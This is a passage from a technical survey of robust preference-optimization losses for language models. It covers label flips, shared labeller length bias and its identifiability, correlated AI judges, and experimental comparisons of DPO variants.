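In the earlier example of such a model, the shorter answer was better in 60 hard pairs with a flip rate of 0.35, and the longer answer was better in 40 easy pairs with a flip rate of 0.05. If the model can learn only one general preference about length, training on clean labels gives the longer answer a probability of 0.40. DPO on the noisy labels gives 0.59. FA-DPO with the exact flip rates gives 0.94, because it treats the labels on easy pairs as much better evidence of that preference. rDPO with the same pair-by-pair rates would recover 0.40, since its loss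 averaged over the random flips equals the clean loss for any model.

A second theorem shows that the regression converges to the right parameters if the language model already predicts the clean preferences correctly. Each theorem thus assumes the other's conclusion, and neither shows that alternating between the two phases reaches the right answer from an imperfect starting point.

### RE-PO and R3M

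In *RE-PO* (2025), Cao, Xu and colleagues estimate one reliability per annotator. Let η be the probability that an annotator reports the clean label. The probability that a given label is correct is then

w = ησ(d) / [ησ(d) + (1 − η)σ(−d)].

RE-PO uses w as a soft label for the pair and sets η to the average w over the annotator's labels. If an annotator has η = 0.9 and the model contradicts one of their labels by a margin of 3, that label has w = 0.31 and a gradient weight of w − σ(d) = 0.26. The exact likelihood gives the same weight at ε = 0.1, and the two gradients agree at every margin. RE-PO's contribution is to learn a separate flip rate for each annotator. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the clean preferences perfectly.

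R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) propose in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treats wrong labels as rare outliers. It adds a shift δ to the margin of each pair and charges for it:

R3M loss = −log σ(d + δ) + λδ.

R3M uses a large shift to account for a label to which the model assigns low probability. The shift that minimizes the loss is log(1/λ − 1) − d, or zero if that is negative. With this shift, R3M caps DPO's gradient weight at λ. In the example of 100 pairs with 10 backwards labels, setting λ = 0.1 cuts the combined weight of the wrong labels from 9.8 to 1.0 and leaves that of the correct labels at 1.6. If the model contradicts a label, the label keeps a weight of λ however confident the model becomes.

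Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the learned rewards vanishes as the dataset grows, if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant flip rate of 10% violates this condition. The theorem also uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the loss above, which is high enough that the best shift is always zero and R3M reduces to ordinary training. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer R3M to ordinary training.

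### RW-DPO, one weight per pair

Luo and colleagues give every pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, which replaces 1 − εᵢ in the FA-DPO loss. At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 its label is reversed. Maximising the likelihood alone would set w = 0 for every label the model contradicts, so training would reinforce the model's existing preferences. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering w. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises steeply at first as w falls, which keeps mildly contradicted labels at full weight. It then flattens and stays constant below a chosen saturation weight, so strong evidence can still reverse a label.

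The margins grow during training, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs. RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust standard deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Call the result z. A label keeps its full weight on the first pass unless z is below −c, where c is a setting called the cut. For labels beyond the cut, the update is

new w = p(1 + t) / [2t(1 + p)], with t = tanh(|z|/2),

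capped at 1. Here p is the slope of the penalty at the current weight. It starts at e^c − 1 and falls to zero at the saturation weight, so a label that has lost some weight becomes cheaper to distrust further.

With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, p starts at 1.72. If the margins stay fixed, the weights develop as follows:

| Standardized margin z | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Final weight |
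|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| −3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0, on pass 7 |

The drop to 0.67 accounts for most of the effect. If one robust standard deviation equals one unit of margin, the label at z = −3 has a gradient weight of 0.95 under DPO, 0.04 after the first pass, and −0.05 after full reversal. Reversal adds little because the model already ranks the pair opposite to the label.

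In their language-model experiments, Luo and colleagues set the cut to 0.85 and the saturation weight to 0.005. With these settings no weight can fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO reduces the weight of suspicious labels but never reverses a label. They chose these values because margins identify flipped labels less clearly in a language model than in their simulations.

Luo and colleagues' theory covers a simpler case, in which the margin is a weighted sum of fixed features and each label is either fully reliable or reversed. They prove that the weights and the estimated direction of preference (the relative importance of the features) become accurate as the dataset grows. Unlike R3M's guarantee, this one holds when a fixed share of labels is wrong, but it requires the true margins to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of pairs and the cut to shrink toward zero. They say that their language-model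 settings fall outside the theory.

### PLC-DPO, which adds ties

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) splits each pair among clean, flipped and tied states. The clean state uses the DPO loss, and the flipped state uses the DPO loss with the label reversed. The tied state uses log(1 + e^|d|), which is lowest at d = 0 and so pulls the two responses together.

PLC-DPO bases the split on z, a standardized margin with a running average subtracted. The clean state's score rises with z, the flipped state's falls with z, and the tied state's falls with |z|. A softmax turns the three scores into weights that sum to 1. With equal starting weights and all temperatures set to 1, the weights at z = −2 are 96% flipped, 2% clean and 2% tied, and at z = 0 they are one third each.

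A confidence gate then mixes this corrected loss with ordinary DPO. The gate is closed when the three weights are equal and opens as one of them comes to dominate. Training starts with a warm-up on DPO alone, which lasts 7% of the run by default.

Subtracting the average margin can make z negative even when the model agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin and the standard deviation are both 1, a pair with d = 0.5 has z = −0.5. Under the same simple settings, the flipped state gets the largest weight for this pair, 58%. RW-DPO therefore leaves the margins uncentred, so that a negative z always means the model disagrees with the label.

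The tied state's weight rises only slightly on real ties. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, it averaged 0.08 when annotators were unanimous and 0.10 when most of them called the pair a tie. When Cho and colleagues tested a trained model on pairs with exactly equal scores, the tied weight was 0.094, compared with 0.084 on ordinary pairs. The flipped weight rose more, from 0.127 on ordinary pairs to 0.194 on the equal-score pairs. PLC-DPO thus weakens the training update from ties mostly by splitting it between the labeled preference and its reverse. In an ablation on the original UltraFeedback labels, removing the flipped state lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%, and removing the tied state lowered it to 57.6%.

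### Flips that no loss can find

Luo and colleagues calculate how well any method could spot a flip from a single label. Suppose the true margin d is known exactly, and that before seeing the label a flip is as likely as not. A clean label names the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped one names the worse response with the same probability. The best rule is to call a label flipped when it names the worse response. This rule is wrong with probability

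1/(1 + e^|d|).

At d = 0 this is 50%, no better than a coin toss. Real flip rates are usually below one half, which changes the best rule. If only 10% of labels are flips, a label that names the worse response is more likely to be a flip than an honest minority choice only when e^|d| exceeds 9, or |d| exceeds 2.2. On closer pairs the best policy is to flag nothing and miss every flip:

| Size of the true margin | Clean preference for the better response | Lowest error, even odds | Lowest error, 10% flips |
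|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 10% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Finding every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n. For 20,000 pairs, that is a margin of 9.9, at which only one labeller in 20,000 would honestly choose the less preferred response. Few preference datasets consist of pairs with such strong agreement.

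The limit applies to individual labels. FA-DPO and RE-PO pool many labels, so they could in principle learn, for example, that 30% of the labels on some kind of pair are flipped without knowing which ones. Missed flips on close pairs also do limited damage if they are random. Luo and colleagues point out that clear-cut pairs determine the direction of preference, while close pairs mainly determine the size of the rewards, and that missed flips make those rewards smaller.

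### A model that judges its own training labels

All five losses assess labels with a model that has learned from those same labels. The likelihood alone doesn't determine whether the model's assessments are right. Reversing every preference of the model and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves RW-DPO's likelihood unchanged. FA-DPO and RE-PO have the same symmetry. All three resolve this ambiguity by treating the labels as reliable at the start. RW-DPO and FA-DPO begin with ordinary DPO, and RE-PO starts every annotator's reliability at one half or higher.

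RW-DPO's theory assumes that the initial fit already points in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues expect DPO to satisfy this assumption when label flips are independent of the features and the features are distributed symmetrically, because such flips shrink the margins without changing their direction. They add that flips that depend on content can break the assumption even when most labels are correct.

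For example, in 80 of 100 pairs the better answer is longer, and in the other 20 it is shorter. If labellers get those 20 wrong, every label favours the longer answer, and DPO can fit all the labels by learning to prefer length. RW-DPO then leaves all 100 weights at 1, although 20% of the labels are wrong. If a few of the 20 pairs are labelled correctly, RW-DPO lowers their weights and PLC-DPO trains on the reverse of their labels.

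More passes may not correct a bad start. In the theorem for RW-DPO, the bound on the error in direction more than triples with each pass, and Luo and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that further passes help. For FA-DPO, the reply to the circularity objection relies on the warm-up and the small number of features, which make it harder for the model to dismiss individual labels as flipped. But any bias that DPO learns during the warm-up carries over directly into the estimated flip probabilities.

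Cho and colleagues address the problem most directly, calling it self-confirmation. PLC-DPO computes the three weights from the current model but blocks the gradient through them, so the model can't lower its loss by reclassifying a pair. Corrections also start slowly, with only 1.9% of the total made in the first fifth of training.

To test whether PLC-DPO's early mistakes lead to more mistakes, the researchers reversed 20% of the labels at random. The average flipped weight was 0.47 on the reversed pairs and 0.20 on the rest. A randomly chosen reversed pair had a higher flipped weight than a randomly chosen unreversed one 73% of the time. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left this figure unchanged, which suggests that PLC-DPO was not amplifying errors from its first corrections. On 8,000 held-out pairs with their original labels, the flipped weight also predicted where an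 independent reward model would disagree with the dataset. A randomly chosen pair on which they disagreed had a higher flipped weight than one on which they agreed 78% of the time.

Luo and colleagues report a less favourable result for PLC-DPO. When 10, 20 and 30% of pairs were flipped, those pairs received 10, 20 and 30% of its total correction, as they would if corrections were random. RW-DPO's shares were 26, 43 and 51%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from the final model, which may have memorized some of the flips after two epochs, but used RW-DPO's weights from the second epoch itself. Both methods beat DPO even without added flips, so their gains may not come only from finding wrong labels.

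The self-confirmation checks mostly cover the easy case of random flips, which tend to leave the initial direction intact. Agreement with another reward model is also weak evidence if both have learned the same preference for length, and that reward model was also the judge in the main experiments. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the trained model and its reference share systematic errors. They suggest a longer warm-up or better calibration for data unlike the training set, but if the error comes from the labels, a longer warm-up only gives the model more time to learn it.

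## What labels alone cannot reveal about shared errors

A developer who estimates flip rates, reweights pairs and compares labellers with one another can still miss an error that all the labellers share, because that error can produce the same labels as a real preference.

Suppose that in every pair in some set, the shorter answer's true reward is 0.5 higher than the longer answer's. All labellers favour length, which adds 1.0 to the reward they perceive in the longer answer. They therefore perceive the longer answer's reward as 0.5 higher and choose it in σ(0.5) = 62% of comparisons. Without the bias, they would choose it in σ(−0.5) = 38%.

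Suppose instead that the labellers have no bias and the longer answer is better by 0.5. It again wins 62% of comparisons. In both cases, DPO fits 62%, and with ε = 0.1, cDPO fits 60% and rDPO fits 65%. In the first case, cDPO therefore softens the shared error and rDPO strengthens it, but neither reverses it. A loss that turned 62% into 38% would be wrong in the second case, so no loss that uses only the labels can be right in both.

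### The identifiability theorem

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a general version of this. Their method extends DPO with a bias parameter for each labeller, and the developer declares which attribute the bias concerns. Let g(y) be 1 if response y has the attribute, such as being the longer of the two, and 0 otherwise. Labeller k, with bias θₖ, prefers A to B with probability

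σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ[g(A) − g(B)]).

Adding a constant c to the reward of every response that has the attribute, and subtracting c from every labeller's bias, leaves the probability of every label unchanged for any value of c. If only A has the attribute, the reward difference rises by c and the bias term falls by c. If both responses have it, or neither does, both terms stay the same.

The theorem shows that this is the only ambiguity the bias parameters add, so the labels determine the difference between any two labellers' biases but not the average bias. DPO already has another ambiguity, because adding the same amount to the rewards of both responses in a pair has no effect on the label.

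All solutions that minimize the loss assign the same probability to every label. The loss is −log σ of a sum of rewards and biases, and −log σ is strictly convex. If two of these solutions disagreed about a label's probability, the solution halfway between them would have a loss below the minimum, which is impossible.

For two of these solutions to give the same probabilities on a pair in which only one response has the attribute, the change in the reward difference from one solution to the other must cancel the change in bias for every labeller who judged that pair. The reward difference is the same for all of these labellers, so their biases must all change by the same amount. If shared pairs of this kind link all the labellers in a chain, that amount is the same for everyone and is the constant c. Otherwise, each separate group of linked labellers has its own unknown constant.

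In the length example, give three labellers biases of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. They choose the longer answer 52%, 62% and 71% of the time. Each row of this table explains those figures equally well:

| c | Quality of the longer answer minus the shorter | Biases of the three labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | −0.5 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.4, 0, 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9, −0.5, −0.1 |

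The third labeller always favours length by 0.8 more than the first, but the labels don't show whether the first labeller likes or dislikes length. Comparing answers of similar length doesn't help, because it only ranks long answers against long ones and short answers against short ones, while c moves all the long answers up or down relative to the short ones.

The choice of c has a large effect on the trained model, because the odds of a response with the attribute, relative to its counterpart without it, are multiplied by e^(c/β). At β = 0.1, raising c by 1.0 multiplies those odds by about 22,000.

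### Simplicity and correlations don't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a similar conclusion in a broader setting. Even if an observer knows everything a person would do, any set of wants fits that behaviour unless the observer makes assumptions about how well the person pursues what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. An explanation in which someone wants the opposite and pursues it backwards is hardly longer than the ordinary one. One of the simplest explanations is that people want exactly what they choose, which treats every shared bias as a preference. DPO assumes something close to this about labellers. The argument is only partly formal, because simplicity depends on the language in which the explanation is written.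 The BA-DPO theorem doesn't rely on simplicity. It assumes that labellers make only one kind of error, a fixed bias toward a known attribute, and shows that the labels still leave one number undetermined.

Comparisons can also fail to show how strong preferences are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that gives each response an average reward and a standard deviation. Multiplying all of these by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged, so strong preferences with a lot of noise look the same as weak preferences with little noise. To address this, the paper proposes labeling individual responses by whether each one clears two fixed quality thresholds.

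*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) appears to avoid these limits by separating quality from shared biases without using any correct answers. It analyses how the scores of 11 to 20 AI judges vary together and extracts several common factors, one of which should be quality. One of its two versions was the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets.

Correlations among the judges' scores don't show which shared factor is quality. For numerical scores, CARE by default picks the factor that explains the most shared variation. If length sways the judges more than quality does, it will pick length. With this default, CARE matched the reference labels on SHP, a collection of forum preferences, 54% of the time, compared with 63% for majority voting. A wrongly chosen factor could explain this, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. When the default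 is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings or choosing a factor that affects many judges about equally. Both options rely on information or assumptions from outside the scores.

### Why more labels and more judges don't help

In the length example, a single labeller picks the longer answer 62% of the time, a majority of nine 78%, and a majority of 100 about 99%. Random errors fall in both directions and average out, but the shared bias always favours the longer answer, so adding labellers makes the majority more likely to pick the wrong one.

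Correlation between judges also limits how much random error averages out. Suppose each of m judges makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

s²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m.

For n independent judges it would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges,

n = m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. However many more judges the developer adds, the number never exceeds 1/ρ:

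| Judges | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | Effective number, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.7 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate logically, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the first five provided 90% of that. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation, judges with the same error rates but independent errors were right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even when they used the correct answers.

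Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the same formula to preference pairs. Their main panel of ten judges, made up of five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 92% on average, but had an error correlation of 0.56 despite coming from different developers, and counted as only 1.4. Adding weaker judges to a larger frontier panel raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but this mixed panel was right slightly less often than the three frontier models, 91.5% against 93.3%.

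Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of labellers doesn't predict how often a majority is right. In the length example, if a dataset contains only pairs in which the shorter answer is better by 0.5, each labeller errs 62% of the time, independently of the others. The correlation between their errors is zero, so 100 labellers have an effective number of 100, but their majority is almost always wrong. If the dataset also contains an equal number of pairs in which the longer answer is better by 0.5, labellers err on 18% of those pairs, and their errors across the whole dataset have a correlation of 0.20. The labellers have the same bias in both datasets, but it produces a correlation only when it makes them less accurate on some pairs and more accurate on others.

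A developer also cannot calculate ρ from the votes alone, because identifying an error requires knowing the correct answer. In Kohli's test, a bias that the AI models shared with most of the 100 people would not have counted as an error.

### When the shared preference may be real

A preference for longer answers does not prove that labellers are biased, since longer answers may be better. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) makes this point about its own first experiment, in which GPT-4 generally preferred the longer of two creative answers by the same model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias but leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of length. People often value supporting evidence, and some ask for a detailed answer.

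Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from content. With GPT-4 as the judge, an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse than normal ones. Detailed answers beat normal ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information.

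This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not judging by length alone, but it doesn't show that the extra information was worth reading. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose the shorter answer. The result also may not hold for weaker judges, such as those that preferred the padded lists in the earlier test.

Preferences can look less reliable when checked against a separate standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) scored medical answers on clinical criteria. The preferred answers were consistently longer but tended to score worse on the criteria most important for safety. More fundamentally, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in how a question is presented, so a leaning that many labellers share may come from the labelling task itself.

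### Trusted labels

The most direct way to estimate the constant c is to collect some labels from people known not to have the bias. In the length example, these labellers would choose the longer answer 38% of the time, compared with 62% for ordinary labellers, which gives a bias of 1.0 in log-odds. If the quality gap is the same for every pair, 100 of their comparisons give an estimate of it with a standard error of about 0.2, which is just enough to show that the shorter answer is better. Ferrara and colleagues suggest this remedy but leave it to future work.

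Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show how trusted labels can correct a large set of AI labels during DPO training. An existing method, which they build on, computes three gradients: one from human labels on n pairs, one from AI labels on the same n pairs, and one from AI labels on N other pairs. It combines them as

human gradient on n pairs + λ × (AI gradient on N pairs − AI gradient on n pairs).

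If both sets of pairs come from the same source, the bracket is zero on average, so the AI labeller's bias cancels for any λ, while the additional AI labels reduce the noise. With λ = 1, this means training on the AI labels and adding a correction measured on the human-labelled pairs. In the length example, the correction moves the target from 62% to 38%.

The number of human labels still limits the result. Frankel and colleagues prove that the variance of this gradient can't fall below S/n, however many AI labels the developer adds. S is the part of the variation in the human gradients that the AI gradients don't predict. ABC-Align therefore accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. If B is the size of the AI labeller's bias in the gradient, the best weight on the correction, when AI labels are plentiful, is

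B²/(B² + S/n).

When B² equals S/n, the method removes half of the bias. It removes less when human labels are few or the bias is small, because a full correction would then add more error from noise than it would remove.

All of this assumes that the trusted labels are correct. If the human labellers also favour length, the correction preserves their bias. Even correct labels may not reveal a failed correction if they cover only a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a developer removes one bias from a reward model, no score on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another attribute or makes the model worse, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. Training then moves the language model toward other responses, where the corrected reward may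 behave differently. In the paper's experiment, penalising length shortened a model's answers but also made the model overconfident. Some of the checking must therefore cover responses that the trained model writes.

### A declared attribute and a target rate

A developer can also settle c by deciding how often the model's responses should have the attribute. To move this rate from p to a target t, BA-DPO changes the reward of the attribute by

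c = β[log(t/(1 − t)) − log(p/(1 − p))].

Suppose a model signs its letters with a woman's name 90% of the time and the developer wants 50%. At β = 0.1, the reward adjustment c needed to reach that rate is −0.22. If the rate varies between prompts, a simple search finds the right c. The adjustment doesn't change how well the rewards and biases together fit the labels, because it moves them along a direction that the labels don't determine.

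This requires an attribute that a program can detect and a rate that somebody can defend. Equal use of men's and women's names is a plausible target, but length has no comparable target because the right length depends on the question. For attributes like length, Ferrara and colleagues keep the rate of the reference policy, which is also BA-DPO's default. This default comes from starting at the reference policy with all biases at zero, after which training puts most of the shared leaning into the bias parameters. The loss doesn't enforce it.

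In the length example, keeping the reference rate means treating the longer answer's whole lead of 0.5 as bias. The model is then indifferent between long and short answers, at 50%. If the shorter answer is better, this removes only half of the error in log-odds. If the longer answer is better and the labellers are unbiased, it removes a real preference. The method can't do better in one case without doing worse in the other, because the labels are the same in both cases.

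### Known differences among labellers

The labels already show how labellers differ, so knowing one labeller's true bias is enough to work out all the others, provided that shared pairs link them. Choosing that labeller is difficult. In the table with three labellers, assuming that the one least drawn to length is unbiased corresponds to c = 0.6 and puts the longer answer ahead by 0.1, which is still wrong. Assuming that the biases average to zero puts the longer answer ahead by 0.5, as DPO does. Knowing that one labeller is an expert helps only if expertise removes the bias.

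Some of these choices concern facts. For example, a pharmacist can check whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine. Others are normative, such as whether a model should write at length because most people like it, or use a dialect less often because labellers marked it down. Even someone who knew all of the labellers' biases would still have to decide which of their preferences the model should follow. Ferrara and colleagues say that the people affected should help decide what counts as bias.

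## Experiments with randomly flipped labels

Researchers can test how well a loss handles random flips by swapping the winner and loser in a known share of pairs, which is the kind of error that cDPO and rDPO assume. In the experiments below, rDPO sometimes beats DPO and sometimes ties with it, while cDPO is rarely better than DPO and often worse. Losses that give less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking do best, but they also tend to beat DPO when no labels have been flipped.

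### Film reviews with 40% of labels flipped

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task that a program can score. GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier rated how positive each continuation was. The researchers generated four reviews per opening, which makes six pairs, and let the classifier pick the winners. They dropped pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other, then flipped each label in the 10,000 training pairs with probability 0.4. The trained models earned these average scores, where 1 is the most positive:

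| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hinge loss | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The standard deviations are close to what they would be if every review scored either 0 or 1, so each average is roughly the share of reviews that were positive. DPO produced a negative review about one time in eight, cDPO about one time in six, and rDPO almost never. The standard deviations measure the spread between reviews, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. DPO's dip to 0.72 at 400 steps suggests that the results can vary a lot.

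The task suits rDPO unusually well. The classifier always prefers the more positive review, so the clean preference on every pair is 100%. After the flips, 60% of labels would be correct. With enough labels, DPO would settle at a margin of 0.41 and cDPO with ε = 0.4 at 0.08, while rDPO would keep widening the margin, which is correct when the clean preference is certain. The score also has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so it wouldn't penalize rDPO for doing this.

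Label smoothing, which had hurt in DPO, helped when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The average score was 0.78 with the ordinary reward loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction.

Their second experiment used HH-RLHF dialogues with the original labels and no added flips. Both cDPO and rDPO used ε = 0.1. A judge compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and the table gives the improvement in win rate over the starting model, in percent:

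| Model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

rDPO led again and cDPO came last, with a larger model and a different judge. But the value 0.1 was the best of four for rDPO, and cDPO simply inherited it. Since nobody knows which of these labels are wrong, the result also can't show whether rDPO gained by correcting errors or by moving the model further from its starting point.

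### One pass over dialogue data

Nishimori and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs, taken from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1 for every loss. rDPO received the true flip rate. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers, on 1,024 test examples. The win rates, in percent, were:

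| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 20% | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's mixed loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
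| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

rDPO stayed within half a point of DPO at every flip rate. With no flips, the two are the same loss, so the figures in those columns measure one method twice. They differ by 0.1 points. Each win rate is an average over ten rounds of sampling answers, and the significance tests use the same ten rounds. They therefore leave out the variation between training runs.

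With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 points on UltraFeedback. More than half of each lead was already present with no labels flipped, when the gaps were 1.3 and 3.0 points. The original labels may contain errors that the sigmoid loss handles better, or the sigmoid loss may have some advantage unrelated to errors. The ramp loss is also symmetric, yet on HH-RLHF it did no better than DPO with 40% of labels flipped.

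### Two passes over UltraFeedback

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.01, updating only small add-on matrices (LoRA). They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate and trained each model three times. An open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, judged the answers to 2,000 prompts. The opponent was DPO trained for two passes on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means that a model is as good as clean-label DPO:

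| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean with flips | Mean with flips, after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 | 30.0 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 29.3 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 30.4 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 39.2 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 39.3 |

After one pass, DPO, cDPO and rDPO were about one point apart. After two passes, rDPO led DPO by 4.6 points and cDPO trailed DPO by 3.9. This fits their gradient weights, which make the choice of loss matter only once the margins have spread out.

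PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are tied, and neither got worse as the flip rate rose from 10 to 30%. RW-DPO's apparent improvement to 55.1% is within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points at that flip rate. Both methods needed two passes to become this stable, as expected for methods that rely on the model's own margins. After one pass, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 48.5% with no flips to 32.6% with 30% flips, and RW-DPO's fell from 48.8 to 31.6%.

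Ranking the losses by accuracy on unflipped held-out pairs almost reversed their order by win rate. With flips in the training data, cDPO averaged 66.2% accuracy, DPO 65.2%, rDPO 64.6%, RW-DPO 63.0% and PLC-DPO 62.4%. Furuta and colleagues similarly found that soft-label DPO predicted preferences best but won the fewest comparisons. A developer who chose among the five losses by held-out accuracy would have picked cDPO, which had the lowest win rate. This mismatch also casts doubt on using accuracy to set ε, as Chowdhury and colleagues did on HH-RLHF.

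### Why rDPO fixes the size of the rewards and leaves their direction alone

A simulation by Luo and colleagues shows more precisely what rDPO corrects. Each pair has 10 or 50 Gaussian features, and the true margin is a weighted sum of them. The researchers drew clean labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped 10 to 40% at random and estimated the weights from 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, a fifth of which they set aside with clean labels to tune each method. They measured the total error relative to the size of the true weights, and the angle between the estimated and true weights, in radians:

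| Method | Total error | Angle error |
|---|---|---|
| Training on clean labels | 0.162 | 0.150 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.377 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.385 | 0.374 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 |

rDPO removed more than a third of DPO's total error and none of its angle error. The reason follows from the two losses. Let x be the features of a pair, θ the estimated weights, and y a number that is 1 if the observed label favours the first response and 0 otherwise. Setting the gradient of the DPO loss to zero gives

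sum of x[σ(x·θ) − ½] = sum of x(y − ½).

The same step for rDPO gives

sum of x[σ(x·θ) − ½] = [1/(1 − 2ε)] × sum of x(y − ½).

Both losses use the labels only through the sum on the right, and rDPO multiplies that sum by a constant. When the features are Gaussian and there are many pairs, making the right-hand side longer makes θ longer without changing its direction. The two estimates therefore have the same direction, but rDPO's is longer.

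Random flips shrink the fitted vector, so its length needed correcting. Its direction was already right on average, and the remaining error is sampling noise. The angle of 0.383 radians is about 22 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for clean labels. The exact likelihood gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the fit, which reduced the angle by only 0.009 radians compared with DPO.

RW-DPO's lead in total error is also small. At 20% flips, its error was 0.285, compared with 0.289 for the exact likelihood. At 10%, its error was 0.227, higher than that of both the exact likelihood (0.212) and rDPO (0.219).

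The direction of θ determines which response ranks higher, while its length determines the model's confidence and its distance from the reference policy. In DPO, β also controls that distance. In a setting like this simulation, DPO with a suitably lower β would produce nearly the same policy as rDPO. Language models may not behave this simply, and in the earlier example with four answers, flips also changed the ranking. Still, tuning β for plain DPO might close much of the gap with rDPO in language-model tests. Luo and colleagues used the same β for every loss, so their experiment doesn't test this.

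### PLC-DPO's own noise tests

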